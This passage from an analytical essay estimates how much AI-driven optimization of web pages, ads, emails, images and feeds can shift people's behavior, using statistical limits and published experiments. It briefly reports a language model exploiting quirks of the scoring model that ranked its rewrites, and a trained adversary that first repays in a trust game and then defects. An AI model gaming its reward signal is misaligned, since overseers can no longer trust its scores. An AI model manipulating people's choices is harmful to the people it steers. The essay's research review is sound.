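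A simpler remedy is to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure it with the rest, then swap the parts and average the results. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found that this works best when the versions are about equally good, and that the uncorrected result is good enough when they differ by an effect size (d) of 0.8. Website tests are almost always closer to the first case. A 5% lift on a 5% purchase rate counts as a big win in the industry, and its d is about 0.01. Berman and colleagues also point out that corrections tend to make estimates less precise, so a company may no longer be able to tell whether its winner beats the existing version.

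Even after allowing for all this, the combined effect of many small changes is not trivial. Kohavi and colleagues cite figures from Airbnb, where 250 experiments on search results raised bookings per visitor by a combined 6% over a year and a half. The successful experiments raised them by an average of 0.3% each. Kohavi and Thomke say Bing's monthly improvements together raised revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. That range is probably too high if Bing calculated it by adding up the results of winning tests. A company can check such a total by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for a year and comparing them with everyone else.

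## Statistical limits on finding and combining small effects

Airbnb ran 250 experiments over a year and a half to raise bookings by 6%. A language model could write 250,000 new variants in far less time, but Airbnb could not expect a thousand times the gain. The gain would depend on how the effects combine, how much the variants differ, how many people Airbnb could test them on, and how differently those people respond.

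### How many large effects can exist at once

Researchers have reported that shark attacks, football results, the weather and words associated with old age all have large effects on what people do. Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2022) show in *The piranha problem* that many such effects cannot all be real unless their causes are closely related. The title refers to the idea that many piranhas cannot share a tank for long.

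The simplest of their theorems concerns factors that vary independently of each other. The square of a factor's correlation with an outcome is the share of the outcome's variance that it accounts for. For independent factors these shares add up, and the total cannot exceed 100%. If p factors each have a correlation of at least t with the outcome, then p × t² is at most 1, so

t ≤ 1/√p.

With 100 independent factors, for example, the correlations cannot all be above 0.1. For a cue that half of people see, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.2.

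The formula gives strict limits when applied to published values of d, a calculation Tosh and colleagues do not make. The smaller of Bargh's two walking-speed results, d = 0.79, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, so at most seven independent cues of that strength could affect walking speed. At the average published nudge effect of d = 0.43, at most 22 independent nudges could affect any one behavior. A similar theorem covers nonlinear effects. A yes-or-no choice contains at most one bit of information, so at most 20 independent cues could each provide a twentieth of a bit about it.

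Tosh and colleagues also work through an example based on the old-age words, which supposedly slowed walking by 13%. If a few words can do that, then so, presumably, can sports words, a ringing phone or a newspaper on a nearby table. Suppose there are 100 such cues, each present half the time and each changing walking speed by 13%. On a logarithmic scale, where percentage changes add up, their combined effect has a standard deviation of

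0.5 × √100 × ln(1.13) = 0.61.

Chance combinations of cues would therefore routinely multiply or divide a person's speed by e^0.61, or about 1.8. A student who normally took 6.4 seconds to walk the hallway in Doyen's experiment might take 3.5 seconds one day and almost 12 the next, without knowing why.

People's walking speed doesn't vary this much, so at least one assumption in the example must be wrong. The cues might interfere with each other, there might be far fewer of them, a few might matter while the rest do almost nothing, or all the effects might be much smaller. At 1% each, the 100 cues would typically change walking speed by only 5%. Each of these explanations is a problem for priming researchers. If cues interfere strongly, for instance, a prime that slows people down in one laboratory may speed them up in another, so no one could rely on it.

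### Setting every cue in the same direction

The theorem is a good argument against a literature that reports many large effects, but a weaker one against the claim that optimization can produce a large combined effect. In the walking example, people encounter cues at random, so most of the effects cancel out. A company that controls a whole page can set every cue to push in the direction it wants.

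A short calculation, which is not in *The piranha problem*, shows how much this could matter. Suppose p cues have equal effects that simply add up, each is present half the time, and together they account for a share v of the variance in some outcome. Each cue accounts for v/p, so moving one from a random setting to its favorable setting shifts the outcome by √(v/p) standard deviations on average. Moving all of them shifts it by

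p × √(v/p) = √(pv).

If 100 cues together explain 1% of the variance, setting them all to push the same way shifts the outcome by √(100 × 0.01), or one standard deviation. Setting them at random would typically shift it by only a tenth of that. If people's inclination to buy follows a bell curve, a shift of one standard deviation would raise the share who buy from 10% to 39%, even though each cue has a d of only 0.02.

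Tosh and colleagues briefly consider inputs that all push in the same direction. Twenty inputs that each add 0.5 on the logistic scale would together add 10, enough to raise a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They call this unrealistic because nobody can predict individual purchases or votes that accurately. But if each input is independently present half the time, all 20 will be present for only about one person in a million. Ordinary data would almost never include such a person, so the lack of near-certain predictions is weak evidence that software could not create the conditions for them. The objection is stronger if the inputs tend to occur together, as Tosh and colleagues think social influences do, because extreme combinations would then be common enough to notice.

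There are better reasons to think √(pv) is too high. One is saturation, since people who have already decided to buy cannot be persuaded again. Another is that an A/B test measures a cue's effect with the other cues at their usual settings. A "recommended" label may help someone who is unsure, but add nothing when nine other features of the page already favor the same option. A page where everything pushes toward one button is also easier to recognize as a sales trick, and then the changes are no longer subtle.

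Cues can also reinforce each other, but strong interactions do not seem typical. Azevedo and colleagues describe an early debate among technology companies about whether to test combinations of changes or to run many tests in parallel and analyze each separately. The industry chose parallel tests, which would give poor results if changes often altered each other's effects.

The assumed size of v matters even more. Explaining even 1% of the variance requires 100 cues with a d of 0.02 each. At a 5% purchase rate, that is a 9% lift from every cue, while most changes at large companies produce less than 1%. If each of the 100 cues gave a 0.3% lift, like the average successful test at Airbnb, and half already had their favorable setting by chance, switching the other half would multiply sales by 1.003^50. The purchase rate would rise from 5% to 5.8%, which is worth a lot of money but is far smaller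 than the jump from 10% to 39%.

*The piranha problem* leaves open whether many small effects can add up in fields other than social science. *The piranha and the polypill* (2025), a blog post named after a pill that combines several drugs, points out that the chances of having a heart attack at a given age, and of dying from one, have fallen for decades. In medicine, many simple interventions may well have a large combined effect. The comparison with persuasion has limits, since a drug that lowers blood pressure doesn't work by persuading the patient.

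### The best of a million variants

Instead of combining many weak changes, a company can search for one exceptional change. If true effects follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation τ, the best of N variants has an expected effect of

μ + τ × z(N),

where z(N) is how far the best of N random draws usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. It grows very slowly and is always below √(2 ln N).

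The table applies this formula to two collections of real tests. For Bing's success rate, removing the average noise from the measured spread leaves a true standard deviation of about √(0.063² − 0.029²), or 0.056%. The other collection is Berman and Van den Bulte's 4,964 experiments on website design. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) reports an average effect of almost exactly zero for these experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.043 in units of d. Some of that spread may be noise, which would make the last two columns too high.

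| Variants | z(N) | Best lift at Bing | Best d, website design | Gain from a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.14% | 0.11 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.22% | 0.17 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.27% | 0.21 | 6.3 points |

Going from 100 variants to a million less than doubles the best result. The formula also assumes that the variants are independent, but a model asked for a million button labels will produce many with nearly the same meaning. If the true effects of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the gain from searching is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain, so a few hundred distinct ideas can produce a better result than a million paraphrases.

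The bell curve underestimates the largest effects at Bing, where the biggest measured rise in 1,466 tests, 1.525%, is more than five times the table's figure for a million variants. Azevedo and colleagues therefore describe the largest effects with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding an effect x is proportional to x^(−α). The best effect among N variants then grows in proportion to N^(1/α). The estimates of α for Bing's success rate range from 1.15 to 1.31, depending on the data and method. If α is 1.29, the slope in one of the paper's plots, testing 100 times as many variants would make the best effect about 35 times as large.

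Extrapolating the power law soon gives impossible results. If the best of 1,500 variants produces a lift of 1.5%, the best of 150,000 should produce about 54%, and the best of 15 million about 1,900%. But if 70% of searches already succeed, the success rate can rise by at most 43%, at which point every search succeeds. In that case, the power law must break down before 150,000 variants. Azevedo and colleagues do not extrapolate this far, and they caution that the slope depends on a small number of extreme results.

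A power law with a slope below 2 also has no finite standard deviation, so one unusual test can greatly change an estimate of the spread. This helps explain why estimates for Bing disagree. A 2019 overview by Azevedo and colleagues uses 0.018%, a third of the figure in the table.

On Bing's two measures of long-run engagement, the estimated slopes are about 4. At that slope, testing 100 times as many variants would make the best effect only about three times as large. Testing many variants therefore seems more useful for changing what people do in a single session than for changing whether they keep coming back.

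### How many people a search needs

The best variant is worth little to a company that cannot identify it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ at the usual level of significance, an A/B test needs about

16 × σ² / δ²

people per version, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. For a 5% purchase rate, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Detecting a rise of 1 percentage point then takes 7,600 people per version, and detecting a rise of 0.1 points takes 760,000. Testing a million versions to that standard would take 760 billion visits, or roughly 90 from every person on Earth.

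Effects on spending are even harder to detect than effects on purchases, because a few customers spend far more than the rest. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) gives an example from Lewis and Rao in which detecting a change of $0.35 in spending per customer would take 1.4 million customers.

However, a search only has to pick a good version, not prove that every version works. Suppose a shop divides 10 million visitors equally among N versions and keeps the best performer. As N grows, each version gets fewer visitors, so the chance differences between versions grow. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) sets out ordinary shrinkage, which multiplies the winner's measured lead by τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error of each result. If τ is 0.1 percentage points around a 5% purchase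 rate, the search should go roughly as follows.

| Versions | Visitors per version | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.16 points | 0.15 points |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.30 points | 0.21 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.78 points | 0.14 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.7 points | 0.06 points |

Beyond about 100 versions, trying more makes the outcome worse. With 10,000 versions, the shop will think it has found a gain of 2.7 points, when the true gain is almost 50 times smaller. It could do better by dropping weak versions early and sending their visitors to the others, but it would still have only 10 million visitors to learn from.

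Fat tails make the problem easier because very large effects are easy to see. A rise as large as Bing's best would stand out in a test with 1 million users instead of 20 million. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that such a test would capture 75% of the value of the larger one, and that Bing could gain about 18% more from its experiments by testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users. A company in this position should run many small tests and look for rare big wins. If its effects follow a bell curve instead, the same strategy will mostly turn up ideas that have little or no effect and tested well by chance.

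### Predicting results instead of measuring them

A company could test on fewer real visitors by using a model to predict which versions will work, or by showing the versions to simulated visitors, which are language models playing the part of customers. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects, the version with the best prediction out of N has an expected lead of r × τ × z(N). Simulated visitors cost little, and using more of them averages out random variation in their answers. But if the model's predictions are systematically wrong about what real people like, adding more simulated visitors won't correct the error, so r stops rising.

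Human forecasts suggest what r might be. In the research that Bowen and colleagues cited, individual behavioral scientists picked the better of two interventions 65% of the time. If predictions and effects both follow bell curves, the chance of picking correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so 65% corresponds to an r of about 0.45. A model with that r, choosing from a million versions, would find one about 2.2 standard deviations above average. Error-free live tests of about 45 versions would find one just as good.

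Prediction is more useful for making a shortlist. If the model in this example picked the 100 most promising of its million versions, and the shop tested those on its 10 million visitors, the winner's true lead would be about 0.36 points instead of 0.21. Perfect predictions would raise it to 0.49. Better models could therefore more than double the 0.21-point lead, but they could not raise it above that of the best existing version.

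In one part of Bing, human raters judged new features offline before live tests, and engineers dropped the roughly one-fifth that did significantly worse. In a preliminary analysis, Azevedo and colleagues found that the ratings were poor predictors of how features would do with real users, so the rejected ideas may have been as good as the rest. This evidence is from 2018 and concerns human raters. A current AI model trained on thousands of past tests might do much better.

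### What personalization could add

Instead of looking for one winner, a system can show different versions to different people. Suppose k versions are equally good on average, and each version's effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of ω. If the system's predictions of those personal differences have a correlation of r with the truth, personalization adds about

r × ω × z(k).

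Suppose the effects of ten versions of a message have a standard deviation of 1 point, and predictions of those effects have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values. Choosing the version with the highest predicted effect then gains about 0.5 points on average over choosing at random. Perfect predictions would raise the gain to about 1.5 points.

Personalization adds little when one version is clearly better. Suppose a new page beats the old one by 2 points on average, and the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 point. Only about 2% of people would do better with the old page, and mostly by a small amount. Even perfect personalization would improve the average result by less than 0.01 points compared with showing everyone the new page.

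A standard A/B test sets only loose limits on how much effects differ between people. Suppose two versions each get 5% of visitors to buy. Perfect personalization would add nothing if the same people would buy under either version, but would double the purchase rate to 10% if entirely different people would buy under each.

Companies can compare groups of people instead, but that takes more data. Detecting a 0.1-point difference in effect between two halves of an audience takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.1 points, or about 3 million per version in the shop's case. A service that the same person uses many times a day has an advantage because it can learn from that person's own history. Measured gains from such systems are better evidence about r and ω than any formula.

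### What political campaigns gain from testing ads

Political ads persuade openly, but campaigns, like the shop, can make many versions, don't know which will work, and have to pay for every test. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed 617 video ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. Survey respondents watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service video, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive includes every eligible test, so publication bias is not a problem.

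The first two columns of figures come from the study, and the others apply the best-of-N formula to them.

| Elections | Average effect (points) | True spread (standard deviation) | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Across these elections, the standard deviation of the ads' effects is about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation above average is about 50% more persuasive than the average ad. The best of a million ads would be about 3.5 times as persuasive as the average.

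Hewitt and colleagues then simulated how much testing ads would help a US Senate campaign. They assumed that ordinary advertising costs $200 per vote gained, each ad costs $15,000 to make, and each test subject costs $2.50. In the simulation, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would gain without it, and 15,197 to the 25,000 that a campaign with $5 million would gain. The richer campaign benefits more because it can afford to run more tests and show the winning ad to more people. At the measured level of variation, the best strategy was to spend about 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing ads.

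These results fit the search formula well. After paying for its tests, the $5 million campaign gets about 1.8 times as many votes per dollar of airtime, so its chosen ad is about 1.6 standard deviations above average. A perfect search would find an ad that good among 10 to 13 candidates. If AI made ads free to produce, and tests were free and exact, choosing from a million candidates could raise the multiple from 1.8 to about 3.5. But with test subjects at $2.50 each, showing each of a million ads to 100 people would cost $250 million, 50 times the campaign's budget.

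Theories about persuasion gave little help in predicting which ads would work best. Research assistants coded the ads for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. The features associated with larger effects changed from one set of elections to another. Within a single set, the main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Test results were more reliable predictors. In data from other studies, ads that did better in one test also tended to do better six months later.

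Campaigns seem convinced that testing is worthwhile. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. The company reports in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the large majority of battleground House campaigns in 2025.

The effects in the table are much larger than a campaign should expect on election day, because respondents had just watched the ad and could not easily skip it. According to the corrections to the study, survey effects are about 100 times those in the field, which would shrink an effect of 1.5 points to 0.015. Hewitt and colleagues allow for this by starting from the $200 cost of a vote, but they assume that good and bad ads shrink by the same proportion, which nobody has tested directly. If the effects of the ads that do best in surveys also fade fastest, testing will gain fewer votes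 than in the simulations.

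## Experiments in which machines optimize the presentation

Formulas that estimate the effect of the best of many variants rely on guesses about how much the variants differ and how well a model can predict people's reactions. Several teams have instead run experiments in which software searches for an effective presentation and real people respond to the result. The searches have found some effects that human designers would almost certainly have missed, but most of these effects involve quick choices with almost nothing at stake.

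### Software that learns to steer choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple task, until it could predict a person's next choice from the earlier ones. They then trained a second program, which they call the adversary, to steer the network's choices toward a goal. They used the network in place of volunteers because this training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on people. They tried the adversary on real people only after its training was finished.

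In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice carried a reward. The adversary tried to make them choose one particular square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it controlled when the rewards came. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that might be expected from equal rewards.

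The adversary did this by assigning the target's rewards when people were likely to choose it. It used up the other square's rewards when the network predicted that the person would not choose that square. As far as participants could tell, the target was more rewarding.

The method depends on a good model of people. An adversary trained against the network that had learned from human choices reached 76% when tested on that network, while one trained against a standard learning formula reached only 58%.

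The timing of rewards determines what people receive for each choice, however, so changing it is not subtle. A supermarket could do something similar by discounting a rival brand only on days when that brand's buyers stay at home.

In another task, people saw 350 symbols and had to press a key for the common one and hold back for the rare one. This comes closer to a subtle change because the adversary could alter only the order of the symbols. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order. That is 23% more errors, but only about 0.6 more per 100 symbols. The people who saw the random order took part earlier, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

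In the last task, the adversary played a trust game. Volunteers could send it money, which the experimenters tripled, and it decided how much to return. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to maximize its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply later and returned nothing in the final round.

Human designers have since done just as well at the task with the two squares. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) won an international competition that tested rival algorithms on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes their entry, a rule they wrote by hand on the theory that people like regular patterns. The rule rewarded the target square at predictable, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke the pattern whenever someone tried the other square.

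People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as with the trained adversary, though the two methods were never compared on the same participants. The effect was large (d = 1.16), but the harm was small. Participants who divided their choices about evenly earned 28 cents, and the rest averaged 24.6 cents.

### Image changes that people barely see

A digital photo is a long list of numbers giving the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel. An image-recognition network turns this list into a score for each category, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers can easily calculate which way to adjust each number to raise the cat score, and adjusting them all slightly can make the network label a truck as a cat. They call the altered photo an adversarial image.

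The adjustments are powerful because they all push in the same direction. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every number mattered equally and the effects added up, coordinated adjustments would have about 388 times (√150,528) the typical effect of random ones of the same size. Setting every cue on a web page to favor one button follows the same logic, but a page has far fewer cues.

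Researchers long assumed that subtle image adjustments designed to influence a neural network did not affect people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this by showing participants two altered copies of the same photo. For example, one copy was adjusted to raise a network's score for "cat", and the other was adjusted toward "truck". The photo showed neither an animal nor a vehicle. Participants had unlimited time to decide which copy looked more like a cat.

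The smallest adjustments changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Participants chose the copy that the network favored 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adjustments of 2 to 16, the average rose to roughly 56%. When the question changed from "cat" to "truck", the answers to the same pair of photos changed, so people were not just choosing the sharper or prettier copy.

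Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects. They altered photos using networks trained to resist adversarial images. Fooling such a network seems to require features that also mean something to people. The 119 participants saw each photo for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest alterations in the main range, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the alterations targeted a particular animal, participants chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

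How the changes were chosen mattered more than their size. Random noise of the same size left people's answers mostly unchanged, and blending in a photo of the target animal, within the same limit, had no effect. Alterations made using an ordinary network also had little effect on people. A human retoucher would be very unlikely to find the right 150,528 adjustments by hand.

These alterations were larger than those in the 52% experiment, averaging about 20 levels out of 255, ten times the limit in that experiment's smallest condition. At this size, the software can draw recognizable parts of another animal into the photo. Participants did not know what the original looked like, but they could see the features that changed their answers. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence of how powerful a search can be than of the effect of changes that go unnoticed.

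The 52% result is the better counterexample to the claim that unnoticed changes do nothing. The effect appeared in several experiments with almost 400 people each, in the direction the researchers had chosen in advance, and the adjustments can pass for ordinary image noise. Independent replications of studies using old-age words and similar primes have produced no comparable effect. A shift from 50% to 52% is a Cohen's d of 0.04, about the size of the average government nudge's effect.

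This result is only weak evidence that such changes could affect a purchase or a vote. Participants had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, often with no sensible answer, so even a very weak signal could affect their choice. When they had to name what was in an altered photo, they made few mistakes. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers had earlier objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that agreement between people and networks on such images was weak and depended on which answers the experimenters offered.

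Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could alter a politician's photo to make the person look more trustworthy, but they did not test this. Even if it worked, voters would have other information about the politician, just as people comparing hotels have prices, locations and reviews as well as photos. A model of how one person chooses a mortgage would also have far less data to learn from than a network that learns to recognize cats from a huge supply of labeled pictures.

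### Ad text trained on past clicks

Advertising gives optimizers much better data about real behavior. Ads openly try to persuade people, but those who see an ad seldom know that a machine chose its wording over other versions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Meta, describes a language model that rewrites advertisers' text to attract more clicks.

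The team used pairs of old ads with the same image and audience but different text to train a scoring model to predict which text would get more clicks. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that the scoring model rated highly. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model over repeated attempts so that its output earns higher scores. Advertisers decided which of the language model's suggestions to use.

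For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or an older one, which had learned by imitating examples of good ad text. Both groups had an AI model, so the test does not show how either model compares with a human writer. Click rates were 6.7% higher with the new model, at about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, or two more clicks per 1,000 views. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.7% to about 13%, and d is only about 0.01.

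The gain may have come partly from the larger number of ad versions, not just from better wording. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often. Having more versions to select from could have raised the click rate even if the new texts were no better on average.

Clicks are also a poor measure of influence over spending. Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for purchases because purchases are rare and the data are noisy. A vague or intriguing line may attract people who leave once they learn what the product is. The experiment used a small model based on Llama 2, far weaker than current models, and trained it only once, on past data. A newer system that kept learning from its own results could do better.

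### Fifty versions of one email

A later experiment at Meta compared AI with human writers directly and found a much bigger difference. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) started with promotional messages written by people. A language model proposed five new versions of a message, a predictive model trained on past A/B tests ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write five more. After many such runs, human reviewers checked the top candidates, and those they approved went to real recipients alongside the human versions. The system gradually shifted toward sending the versions that seemed to be performing best.

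| Campaign | AI versions | Human versions | Recipients | Lead of best AI version over best human version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main email | 40 | 10 | 5.1 million | 45.1% |
| Push notification | 10 | 3 | 2.7 million | 46.7% |
| Second email | 25 | 7 | 2.1 million | 36.2% |

The main test measured whether people opened the email. The winner's curse can explain little of the 45% lead. If the first batch was a third of the total, about 34,000 people received each version. At an open rate of 20%, the standard error would be about 1% of that rate.

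AI emails took all six top places, but this would happen about a quarter of the time even if AI and human emails were equally good on average, because there were four times as many AI emails. People wrote two of the ten best emails, which matches their share of the emails tested. At least half of the AI emails did no better than the average human one.

The gains seem to come more from a few very effective wordings than from a general improvement, since most wordings made little difference. Judging from other figures in the experiment, the best human email was only about 2% better than the average human email, while the best AI email was almost 50% better. This is the strongest field evidence so far that an automated search can find wordings that people miss, because the test included real recipients and the writers' own best attempts.

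The predictive model ranked the emails poorly. The email it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, and the winner was 19th on its list. Its top 30 included five of the six emails that beat every human version, but a random 30 would include five or more of them about one time in five. The predictive model may have been more useful earlier, when it guided the rewriting. In a separate check without real recipients, one round of rewriting improved the text, but second and third rounds made it worse. By then the language model was probably exploiting quirks of the predictive model.

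The practical size of the effect depends on the open rate, which Lee and colleagues do not give. If 20% of people opened the best human email, a 45% lift would add 9 percentage points (d = 0.23). If only 2% did, it would add less than 1 point (d = 0.06). Opening an email is also free and takes only a second, and the researchers did not report purchases or other later actions. New wording can also change what an email promises, and such a change is not subtle.

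### A sign-up form with four times as many sign-ups

An even larger lift comes from the layout of a web page. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one AI agent proposes explanations for patterns in data and another tests them statistically. Given data on a large consumer brand's sign-up forms, the system concluded that forms did best when they were horizontally centered and had a soft shadow around them.

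The brand then split its visitors evenly between the existing page and one with the new design. The new page produced 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, a 344% increase. With a million visitors to each page, the sign-up rate would have risen from 0.34% to 1.51%, or about 1.2 percentage points.

The test changed the form's position and the shadow together, so it cannot separate their effects, and crediting the shadow with the result would be a mistake. The system's first idea was that forms at the bottom of a page do badly. If the old form was there, many visitors may never have seen it, and moving it would be closer to adding an option than to restyling one. A human designer could easily have suggested the move. Experienced testers treat a lift this large as a likely error until a second test confirms it.

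### Matching the message to the person

Some personalization matches messages to each person's psychology. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that closed in 2018, claimed to have swayed voters this way. In the best-known experiment, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook ads to over 3.5 million people. They predicted users' personalities and matched the ads to traits such as extraversion, as *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* explains. They reported up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases with matched ads. If 2 in 10,000 people normally buy, a 50% increase adds one buyer per 10,000.

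Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook does not deliver ads at random. Its software shows each ad to more people like those who have responded to it, so matched and mismatched ads can reach different audiences. Suppose frequent shoppers click on any ad 2% of the time and occasional shoppers 1%. If one ad reaches an even mix of the two groups and the other reaches 80% frequent shoppers, their click rates will be 1.5% and 1.8%. The second ad will seem 20% better even though the two work equally well. The experiment may still have found a real effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

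Later experiments used surveys, so they could assign messages at random. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political messages on one group of people, used machine learning to work out which message suited whom, and tested this targeting on new participants. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting was about 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives. Most of this advantage came from one of the two policies studied. Targeting by more than one personal characteristic was no more persuasive than targeting by one, which is evidence against the theory that a detailed psychological profile gives a campaign special power.

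Language models have made it easy to tailor messages, but the evidence that tailoring makes them more persuasive is mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, in studies with 1,788 participants in total. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found small effects for political ads matched to personality. In its simulation, matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000.

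It is harder for a tailored message to outperform the best general message than an ordinary one. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), GPT-4 wrote arguments of about 200 words for particular political positions. It used some readers' real personal details, used false details for others, and wrote the most persuasive general message it could for a third group. It was instructed to hide the tailoring. The tailored messages did no better than the best general message, as one would expect if the same arguments work on most people.

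Researchers disagree about whether different groups respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), which tests personalization in live debates, acknowledges this dispute but says that most scholars accept that targeting works. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment on social media campaigns that found effects on turnout in particular subgroups but no average effect. Such subgroup results could be due to chance and need a second test.

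Tailored ads do not seem to depend on secrecy. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to political ads matched to people's personalities. The matched ads kept their advantage over unmatched ads even when a warning told people about the targeting. Warnings alone are therefore unlikely to protect people from this kind of influence, but the result also suggests that the ads work mostly because readers find the message appealing.

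## Experiments on feeds and search rankings

Ranking is probably the most widely used form of subtle optimization. A Facebook user's friends post more than she can read, and a web search finds more pages than anyone would open, so software has to rank them. By 2017, Google was producing billions of ranked lists a month and Facebook was ranking posts for over a billion people (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*). Users see the items near the top, but not the rule that put them there or the items it pushed down. Epstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that most Facebook users at the time did not know that software ranked their feed.

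A ranking determines which arguments and news people read, so it could plausibly have larger effects than a purely cosmetic change, such as a button's color. Each post may be open persuasion, with only the selection hidden. Position affects attention. In click data that Epstein and colleagues cite, the first three search results got 62.3% of clicks. This is partly because better results tend to come first, but people also favor the top results when better ones are further down.

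### Fewer emotional posts for a week

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in January 2012. For one week, Facebook omitted some posts containing positive words from one group's feeds and some posts containing negative words from another's. Each post with such words had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted when a user loaded the feed, but it stayed on the friend's own page. Facebook omitted a similar number of posts at random from the control groups' feeds.

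Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in 1,000, from a little over 5%. The test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.13 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. Both effects have a d of 0.02, half that of the average government nudge.

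Kramer and colleagues report d = 0.001 for their smallest effect, a 0.04-point rise in negative words among people who saw fewer positive posts. This is probably a misprint, because calculating d from their test statistic gives about 0.01, and the same calculation reproduces their other three figures. The effect is tiny either way, but they argue that the change to the feed was minimal, that many other things influence mood, and that small effects matter on a platform of Facebook's size.

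The experiment measured only the words people used, and people may match the tone of what they read without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that imitation alone cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. That is reasonable, but those effects were the weakest in the experiment. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words overall, which was a larger change.

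The users did not know about the experiment, and Facebook treated their acceptance of its general data policy as consent. The journal's editor, Verma, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have fully followed the usual principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

### A voting message and the friends who saw it

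On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook placed a message about voting at the top of about 60 million American users' feeds. It contained a reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to measure whether they actually voted.

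The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.17, 95% interval about 0.06 to 0.72). Without the pictures, the estimated effect was 0.00 points, plus or minus about half a point. A reminder to vote is open persuasion, but the pictures are closer to a subtle change, since few people would think that six small photos had led them to vote.

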